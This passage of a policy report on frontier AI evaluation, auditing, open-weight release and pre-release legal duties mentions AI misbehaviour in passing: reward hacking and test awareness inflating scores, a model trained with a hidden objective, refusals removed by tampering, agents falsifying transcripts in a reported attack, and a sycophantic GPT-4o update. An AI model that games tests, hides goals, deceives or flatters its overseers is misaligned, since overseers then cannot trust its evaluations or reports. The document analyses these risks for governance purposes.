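These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. The 30 attempts might be six runs on each of five practice networks. METR also runs each task six times, and it found that on tasks near the limit of GPT-5's ability, the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If all six runs on each network gave the same result, the developer would have only five independent results, and the upper limit for a new network would be 45%. The correct upper limit is probably between 9.5% and 45%, so testers with a fixed budget should usually add networks before they add runs.

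NIST's report AI 800-3 uses statistical models to separate variation between tasks from variation between runs. NIST tested this method on results from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of test runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In a study of 14 models, the Princeton researchers ran each task five times and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. The comment also asks testers to report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were.

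Their advice suits a business that wants a dependable agent, for which a 70% success rate may be far too low. But an unreliable model may still be dangerous, because even a 10% success rate may be far too high if criminals could use it. The call for worst-case results therefore matters more than the call for consistency when testing for dangerous capabilities. According to Princeton University, NIST's draft already describes measuring worst-case behaviour for high-stakes risks, but only as an emerging practice.

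### What result should change a decision

AI 800-2 covers setting objectives, running tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It does not cover deciding what to do about the results, and the network's document excludes even interpreting them. A developer can therefore follow both documents and still have no rule for when a score should trigger stronger protections.

The developer can write its own decision rule before the test. The network considers it best practice for testers to agree on their experiments and a draft report in advance, and the developer could add this rule to that draft. For example, it could commit to treating the model as dangerous unless the test rules out a success rate above 5%. Thirty failed attempts would then not be enough, and the developer would have to run at least 29 more or apply the protections.

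Someone also has to check that a test score reflects what the model can do. Reward hacking can make an agent look more capable than it is, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The network recommends reading transcripts, particularly of failures and odd results, and reporting any sign that the model knew it was being tested. But a model that never mentions the test may still have recognised it, and the network says measuring this awareness remains an open research problem.

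The most serious omission is the type of test. The network's document excludes:

- tests of agents
- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- studies of how much a model helps people
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do
- assessments that need specialist experts

The practice-network test falls under the first of these, and a study of novices falls under the third. The network acknowledges this, says many of its practices also apply to agents, and refers readers to other guides for what is missing. But testers of dangerous capabilities will need those other guides for most of their important work.

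NIST has started to cover more kinds of testing. AI 800-2 covers agents, but only in automated benchmarks. NIST's draft on uplift covers studies of how much a model helps people. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a further draft, AI 200-2, which gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own tests. This method helps competent developers, but it also lets careless ones design easy tests.

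### How quickly a result goes out of date

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures on how fast models are improving. It reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

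If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and a developer repeats a test every six months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, between tests. If a model could do ten-hour tasks at the first test, its successor could do 32-hour tasks by the second.

| Time between tests | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
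| 12 months | 10 times |

Tripling a model's time horizon doesn't make it three times as dangerous, and equal multiples of the horizon need not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises more steadily with task length, so the problem affects comparisons with old models more than comparisons among current ones.

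ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This suggests using the trend to decide how often to test, but being very cautious about a rule that applies protections at an exact horizon, such as 20 hours.

Testing on a fixed schedule is also inadequate by itself, since a developer might finish two training runs in one quarter and none in the next. It makes more sense to test after a set amount of additional training and before each new use, with a maximum interval between tests. The developer has to start early, because METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation. METR spends most of that time restarting failed runs, repairing tasks and checking for cheating.

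### Why measurement is getting harder

METR's earlier set of tasks became too easy, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, was already imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set had few very long tasks and that the human completion times for those tasks were guesses more often than for shorter ones.

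Adding long tasks helps, but they are expensive. Suppose that METR wanted five professionals to attempt each of 50 tasks that take 27 hours. The work would take 6,750 hours and cost $675,000 at a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour. METR would need longer tasks again after the length of tasks that models can complete had doubled a few more times.

Other abilities are hard to score whatever the length of the task. Automating AI research takes judgement, such as choosing a research direction, and nobody can check such choices automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 nevertheless reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz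 expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Good scores on tidy tasks may also overstate what a model can do in an office. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on work inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR has long cautioned that its tasks are cleaner than most real work.

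This is a strong objection to forecasts that AI will soon automate whole research teams, but it is less reassuring about hacking. An attacker gets clear feedback on whether a break-in has worked, can choose targets that suit the model, and doesn't need to understand how a particular office works. Developers should therefore not discount a model's high score on a hacking test just because the model does poorly on their employees' projects.

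Testers also need to see what a model is doing, and AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### How much access outsiders need

A developer that tests its own model benefits when the results are reassuring. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who build it. NIST's MEASURE 1.3 calls for independent assessors "and/or" internal experts who weren't front-line developers, which lets a company rely entirely on its own staff.

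Outsiders can find problems that the staff missed, but only if the company gives them enough access.

| Access | What an assessor can do | What the assessor may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Question the model as a customer would | Abilities behind refusals |
| Queries without safeguards | See what the model can do when nothing blocks it | Abilities that training has suppressed |
| Further training | Try to bring suppressed abilities back | Why the model behaves as it does |
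| Weights and training records | Study the model's inner workings and what it learned from | Faults in how the company guards and uses it |

A 2025 experiment supports giving outside testers more than the ability to query a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, and it failed. Only one team was limited to queries, and the experiment doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. Still, the result is unsurprising, since a model can give innocent answers to any number of questions.

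*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, by Che, Casper and colleagues, shows that further training can undo leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge within 16 steps. An assessor who only asked the model questions might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. That mistake might do little harm if people can only use the model through a well-guarded service, but anyone who steals the weights can do the same retraining.

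Giving assessors deep access to a model conflicts with keeping its weights secure. A company that has cut the number of people who can reach the weights from 300 to 20 won't want to send copies to three testing firms, each with its own laptops and employees. It usually doesn't have to, because the assessor can send in training data or a measuring program, and the company can run it on its own guarded machines and return the results. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists other options, including tiers of access, "clean rooms", and permissions that expire or limit how much an assessor can see at once.

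Working through the company can delay an assessment. Under the strictest rules, somebody has to approve every program that runs near the weights, so an assessor with two weeks before a launch could spend most of that time waiting. The assessor also can't see which model the company tested, and so has to trust the company's account. A digital fingerprint of the tested weights would help, because the assessor could later compare it with the fingerprint of the released model.

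Some reviews involve even less direct access. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions when it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. This approach keeps secrets inside the company and can expose a weak argument, but it is much less likely to expose a false answer, especially one the company believes.

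### Who pays and who may publish

Where no law requires an audit, the developer decides whether to have one, chooses the assessor and often pays. An assessor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Gomez and colleagues add that the conflict is worse when the same firm also sells advice or tools to the company, a problem that financial regulators know well. Government institutes such as AISI don't need the developer's money, but they may still need its goodwill to get access before a release. If every developer paid into a common fund and someone else appointed the assessors, that would remove more of the pressure.

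Control over publication can matter as much as money. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from an unusually open review. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did so to protect information that could speed up other developers.

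METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether any finding depended on it. These terms are valuable because they at least show readers where evidence is missing. But Newsroom America summarises the study as finding that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, and outsiders can't check such an important claim from the unredacted evidence alone. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might have read it differently.

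Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since publishing techniques that speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. A second independent reviewer could read the full version in confidence and report only whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Future contracts should also set a deadline for the company's redactions, because a warning is much less useful if it is published after the launch.

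### What internal auditors could add

Outside assessors usually spend a few weeks examining one model. Internal auditors work for the company all year but report to its board, so the managers they examine can't simply overrule them. Banks and listed companies have had internal auditors for decades, but few frontier developers seem to have them.

Gomez and colleagues divide their possible work into three levels:

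| Level | What auditors would check | How soon findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether capability tests and refusals work | Quickly | High |
| System | Protection of weights, logging, incident response | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who approves a release, and on what information | Slowest | Low |

Governance audits are cheap and their findings stay valid longest, but on their own they can miss a disaster. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, an American credit agency that had a huge data breach in 2017. It had documented its risks and incident procedures but had failed to patch a known flaw. A frontier developer could likewise have an excellent release committee that relies on results from a badly run test.

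Auditors could catch this by following one decision from start to finish. They would choose a recent release and find the rule the company wrote before the test. They would then compare the raw results with the summary that reached the committee, and check whether the promised protections were in place on launch day. This would reveal failures that a tester who sees only the model can't find.

The company also has to decide who does the auditing. Its own employees can see secret material without it leaving the company, but critics may accuse them of judging their own work, and an engineer who joins the audit team shouldn't review controls they recently designed. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it needs the most access to secrets and knows the company least. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief auditor who brings in specialists for particular jobs.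 The arrangement can change over time. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced team in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

Other industries typically audit their high-risk areas once a year. At the growth rate METR currently measures, time horizons would grow tenfold between audits. An annual audit could therefore suit the rules on who may stop a release, but it would be much too infrequent for the tests. Gomez and colleagues suggest more frequent audits for the fastest-changing areas, continuous automatic checks, and quick reviews, lasting six to eight weeks, after a surprise. Even a quick review would often finish after the launch unless the company agreed to wait.

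All of this takes up the audited teams' time, and the people who answer auditors' questions are often the same safety staff who run the tests. The proposal also rests on experience in other industries, since no frontier developer has published results from a full internal audit function. One company could test the proposal most easily by appointing a chief auditor, who would trace its next release decision and give the findings to the board before the launch.

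## Deciding whether to publish model weights

A company can withdraw a model it offers as a service if an auditor discovers after launch that the release committee relied on a badly run test, but it can't withdraw published weights. In April 2025, OpenAI returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had more than 3 million downloads a month.

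### The controls that disappear

| Control | Model offered as a service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on users | The developer can verify customers and close accounts | Anyone can get a copy |
| Filters | The developer blocks dangerous requests and answers | Users can switch the filters off |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for signs of misuse | The developer sees only the copies it runs itself |
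| Correction or withdrawal | One update reaches every user | Old copies keep working |

General risk management frameworks are written for systems that someone can still control after release. NIST, for example, calls for a way to switch a system off. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) finds that current governance frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can withdraw.

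A model's trained refusals remain in place when its weights are published, but a single competent team can train them away and upload the result for everyone else. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already adapted thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### A framework for open-weight models

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, tries to fill this gap. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops the GLM series of open-weight models. Z.AI therefore helped write guidance for its own products.

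The November framework is adapted from a broader one that Concordia published with Shanghai AI Lab in July. Both sort models into three zones. For models in the middle (yellow) zone, the July framework relies on checking users' identities, restricting what passes through the developer's service, and overseeing where people deploy the model. None of this works for published weights, so the November framework focuses instead on the period before release and on the websites that host models.

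| Zone | Decision on the weights |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish, with documentation and a way to report problems |
| Yellow | Release in stages or to a restricted group |
| Red | Suspend or postpone release |

An open-weight model should enter a stricter zone at a lower level of ability than a closed one. The developer assesses what a well-resourced attacker could make the model do through further training, then considers who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how well society could cope.

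The framework recommends judging these factors holistically but doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be, so an assessor can't test which side of it a model falls on. Society's ability to cope is an especially difficult factor to apply, because a model might be tolerable in a country with excellent cyber defences and dangerous in one without them. Published weights are available in both countries, so the developer should probably judge by the less prepared one.

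The framework also leaves loss of control out of its list of hazards, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. It keeps the July framework's red lines for this danger. The reason for the omission seems weak, because OpenAI can order its own research agents to stop, but nobody can give that order to a copy running on someone else's computers.

### Before training: leaving out dangerous knowledge

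The most durable protection is to keep a model from ever learning dangerous information. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Some were trained on the full text, and others on a version without biology documents that could help somebody make a weapon.

The filter first looked for words from a list, such as "pathogen". Any document with at least two of them went to a small language model trained to recognise the dangerous material, and its classification was final. The researchers also tried using the word list alone, which removed about 8% of the main training set. The two-step filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

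The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never saw the options side by side. In this format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

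The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those later protections but had no effect on the filtered models.

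This is a strong result, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Even the weakest attackers on RAND's scale have up to $1,000. A state could still attack a larger model, which would cost more to retrain, or run a longer attack, which would need more text.

The filtered models could also answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues note that somebody who can find the right passage may not need much help from a model. This is less reassuring if an agent can find and combine 200 passages by itself. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, helped against supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage.

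The questions tested factual knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make one, and the models were far smaller than frontier models. Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. They conclude that filtering seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for niche topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. It is still unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attacking a computer takes much the same knowledge as defending it. Developers worried about hacking therefore can't count on filtering, even though it is the best protection available for biology.

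### After pretraining: removing knowledge and resisting tampering

After training a model, a developer can try to remove knowledge from it, which researchers call unlearning. The knowledge often remains but is harder to reach. The open-weight framework cites work in which as few as ten unrelated examples were enough to undo unlearning.

Other methods try to make a model's refusals survive further training. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common test for these methods and reports results for 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering. Current defences added after pretraining largely failed. The most damaging attack was usually to train the model on prompts designed to get around its refusals.

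Earlier tests greatly overstated how well some defences worked. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes how changing the random starting point, the training data or the wording of prompts had already overturned favourable results for two of them. The study extended testing to six defences and found that protection erodes as training continues. Even if a developer reports that its model withstood 500 steps of training, an attacker may therefore be able to overcome its defences by training for longer.

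A newer idea is to train selected abilities into separate modules, so that a developer could remove the modules with dangerous abilities before publishing the model. Researchers have so far demonstrated this only on a small scale. For now, a developer should assume that a determined attacker can recover whatever the model learned in pretraining.

### Before release: testing what others could make of the model

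Other people will change a model once its weights are public, so testing it only as released isn't enough. Under the open-weight framework, the developer attacks its own model before publishing the weights, by training it further on dangerous material, editing its weights or combining it with other models. The developer also gives auditors full access to the weights.

The gap between what a model will do with and without its safeguards tends to widen as models get larger. The developer should therefore estimate this gap before choosing the model's size, while its plans are still easy to change. The framework also calls for new tests after any material change in training data, tools or the form of release. So a developer that tested its model for use through a service can't simply reuse the results if it later decides to publish the weights.

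### Choices for a borderline model

Suppose that after such tampering, a new model can find serious flaws in common software, and nobody can yet download anything as good. It falls in the yellow zone. The developer has four main choices:

| Choice | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | Everyone gets the benefits immediately | So do attackers, permanently |
| Release in stages | Defenders can prepare, and the developer can still stop before publishing | Nothing is recoverable after the last stage |
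| Give weights to vetted users | Researchers can study the model directly | Each recipient is another place from which the weights could leak |
| Delay, offering only a service or nothing | Controls stay in place | Researchers wait, and someone else may publish first |

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Security partners first tested the model in a controlled setting. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model as a service, and it published the weights once its safety evaluations were complete. The framework presents this as an example to follow but doesn't specify what result would have stopped Z.AI from publishing the weights. If no result would have, the earlier stages served a good purpose but could only delay publication.

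Releasing a model in stages works fairly well when the risk is hacking, because software companies can use the time to fix flaws. It works less well for biological weapons, because a vaccine can take years to develop and distribute. A few months' warning therefore achieves much less, and withholding the weights is easier to justify.

### How much time withholding buys

Withholding a model helps only until someone publishes an equivalent. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a general score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

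Open-weight models seem to lag somewhat further behind in hacking. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. On three simulated networks, Kimi, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June to invited users only. By this measure, Anthropic's restrictions delayed public access to comparable hacking ability by about five months.

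Withholding a model's weights for five months can be worthwhile. If releasing them would add $100 million of harm a year (an invented figure), the delay would avoid about $42 million of harm, and defenders' work in the meantime might bring a lasting benefit. But the developer should subtract the good the model would have done over those months.

The developer of the best open-weight model may gain less time by withholding weights than a closed developer does. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi. If Moonshot had kept Kimi's weights private, Amazon might have published a similar model about three months later, and another Chinese company might have done it sooner. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the actual gap between the best closed and open models could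 be larger.

### After release: what the developer can still do

After publishing a model's weights, the developer can release a corrected version, but it benefits only people who choose to install it. Hidden marks in the weights or in the text the model generates can help investigators trace misuse, although a capable attacker can remove them. Filters are still worth publishing alongside a model because they prevent accidents and save honest businesses from having to build their own.

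Hosting websites have more power than the developer at this stage because they can check who downloads a model and take down dangerous versions. But they are not a dependable barrier. According to the open-weight framework, restrictions on use often disappear when somebody uploads an altered copy. If a model moves into the red zone after release, the framework's only remedy is action by the wider community of hosts, businesses and defenders. It does not settle who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to do harm.

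### Benefits against an irreversible decision

Open weights have safety benefits. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings without asking its developer, and check whether the developer's claims are true. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 as a release that let outsiders do safety research on a model near the frontier. A hospital or power company can run an open-weight model on its own computers to look for weaknesses, without sending secrets to a supplier that might refuse the request or cut off the service.

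Publication also spreads power and lowers prices. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. These examples are excellent reasons not to restrict open models in general, but weaker reasons to publish a frontier model that can break into company networks, because a model that fits on a phone is far less capable.

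The best argument for waiting is that a developer can't recall model weights once they are published. Waiting therefore makes sense when further tests could change the decision. If a comparable model is already available to download, however, waiting protects very little and still deprives researchers and defenders of some benefit.

### What has changed since 2024

The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, concluded in 2024 that it had too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule out future ones. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one. It also recommended tracking the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

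That period is now three to seven months, depending on the measure, and the capability reached by the end of it is much greater. NTIA's conclusion about the evidence in 2024 is therefore not enough to decide what to do about a model released today.

The White House's voluntary testing plan of August 2026 leaves out American open-weight models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the government might review them later if their abilities jump. Testing closed models shows officials what open ones will soon be able to do, but it doesn't show whether a particular open-weight developer has filtered its data, and a review after publication comes too late to keep the weights private. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*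 takes a sensible middle position, opposing a ban but arguing that open models should meet the same kind of risk requirements as closed ones.

Export controls are even less suited to weights that are already public. Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations exempts unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a control on the weights of advanced closed models. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but not to open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

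Officials have more power over a model while its developer still controls the weights. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). If it had published the weights, it couldn't have switched off copies that others had downloaded. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says it was new for the department to treat access as an export.

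A government could instead require a licence before publication. In the United States, this might face a constitutional challenge because it is unclear whether weights count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights count as speech.

An American licensing requirement also wouldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China. Requiring a licence for an American model weaker than Kimi would achieve almost nothing and would encourage people to use Chinese models instead. Requiring one for an American model well ahead of Kimi could delay the spread of its capabilities by some months, if the government imposed the requirement before the first download.

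## Which legal duties apply before a model is released

A licence to publish weights takes effect when a model is finished. By then, the developer has spent months training the model, and its staff may have used it for months more. NIST offers little help in identifying the legal duties that apply during this period. Under GOVERN 1.1 of its framework, an organisation is expected to understand and document the legal requirements that apply to its AI systems, but it has to identify them itself.

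The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain the most important legal duties for a frontier developer before it releases a model. The AI Act comes with a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply. The two state laws are now nearly identical. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's governor objected that RAISE imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and on 27 March 2026 signed amendments that aligned it with California's law.

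The California limits below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law. The New York limits come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that amended the RAISE Act.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Who has the strictest duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
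| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers with models above 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, offices in California and New York, and customers in Europe begins training a model in December 2026. Its staff start using the model in April 2027, and it goes on sale in September. The company has signed the EU's Code.

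### December to March: training

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10^25 operations, which it usually knows before training ends. Article 55 also requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. No assessor could test security against the word "adequate" alone, but the EU's Code of Practice adds some detail. Its signatories name the attackers that their security should withstand, including insiders, and outsiders who lack state backing. The Code exempts a model from these security commitments if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

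Signatories also assess and reduce risks "along the entire model lifecycle". Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that this includes development. Signatories run new evaluations when the model's computing power or access to tools passes certain thresholds.

SB 53 applies from the first day of training, because a "frontier developer" includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of a large enough model. The company must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. "Modification" includes tampering with a checkpoint without stealing it. But the company doesn't have to specify which attackers it will defend against or reach any particular level of protection.

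Training is not one of the ten subjects that California requires a framework to cover. The framework must cover the company's review of risks before it deploys a model or uses it extensively, but not before it starts or continues a training run. A company could therefore comply fully without checking whether its training data has been poisoned or deciding in advance what would make it stop training. OpenAI's safety cases for reinforcement learning go well beyond what California requires.

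From 1 January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nothing about the model, so the requirement is not a licence to train. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Registration has opened, and the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

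### April to August: internal use

In April, the company gives the model to its researchers, who let it edit code and launch experiments. Both state laws explicitly cover this internal use. The company's framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also review its protections before deciding to use the model "extensively internally". Every three months, it sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of these risks.

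California lets the developer replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one, while New York requires the regulator to agree to the change. New York also requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, a phrase California's law doesn't include.

European law is less direct. The AI Act applies to systems that a developer puts into service for its "own use". A recital, which guides interpretation but creates no duty, adds that a model built into such a system counts as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that these provisions probably cover most models that a developer's staff rely on for their work. Under the same recital, some models used for purely internal processes are exempt, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The fictional company should therefore assume that the Act covers its model,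 although these boundaries remain untested.

Now suppose that a thief copies the weights in May and nobody gets hurt. The company's duty to report the theft depends on where the authority is:

| Rules | Is the theft reportable? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| SB 53 | Only if it "results in death or bodily injury" | 15 days from discovery |
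| RAISE Act | Only if it "results in death or bodily injury" | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that a reportable incident has occurred |

This is the worst gap in the two state laws. If the thief used the model in an attack in November, the company would owe California a report only after somebody was injured, six months after it could have warned the state. Requiring confidential reports of every confirmed theft of frontier weights would create little paperwork for the state.

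A model's misbehaviour can be reportable even if nobody is injured. In both states, this includes deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, but it might have qualified because some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts. The rule might not cover an agent that ignored its limits openly.

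### September: release

The most detailed duties apply at release. The company must publish a report "before, or concurrently with" deploying the model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Giving the model to outsiders mainly for testing doesn't count as deployment, so the company can let evaluators test it before publishing the report. The company may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the redactions, and it must keep the unredacted text for five years.

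California does not approve models before release, and neither will New York. A company can publish its report at the same time as it releases the model, leaving outsiders no time to find mistakes beforehand. In the EU, a signatory must give the Commission a detailed report on the model when placing it on the market.

### Does the law begin at market entry?

Kwon and Casper argue that frontier AI law has inherited its assumptions from product safety. The danger from a toaster begins when someone uses it at home, so a law for toasters can start when they go on sale. But a frontier model can do valuable and dangerous work without leaving the company, often with weaker safeguards and more access than a customer would get.

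The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would require developers to hand over code and weights on request. But it would ban only non-compliant deployment, which it defines as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". A company could refuse to comply and use its model internally for years without breaching the ban.

The state laws SB 53 and RAISE explicitly cover internal use and require companies to have a plan for it and provide regular summaries. Kwon and Casper acknowledge this, so their criticism of these two laws is about how well the duties work. Neither law defines "extensively", so it is unclear whether fifty engineers using a model for a week would count, or one agent running unattended for a month. The company also decides which changes to a model are big enough to need a new disclosure. It could assess the model in April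 and then train it further every day until June without a new disclosure, as long as each change was too small to need one under its own criteria.

The summaries are also weak because they omit the evidence behind them. In Europe, developers must submit the detailed model report only when they place a model on the market, so for a model that never leaves the company, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the developer's processes. Users, researchers and journalists can't expose problems in an internal model as they can with a product on sale, because they can't see it.

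The revenue limit supports the market-entry argument better than most of Kwon and Casper's examples. The duties on frameworks and internal use apply only to developers whose group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An independent laboratory with $5 billion from investors but no products would fall below this limit, even if its model were the most capable in the world. It would still have to report critical incidents, but the fines in both laws apply only to large developers. A limit based on spending on computing power would cover this laboratory whether or not it had customers.

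### Does the research exemption cover a test that harms someone?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for the fictional company. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of the company's turnover.

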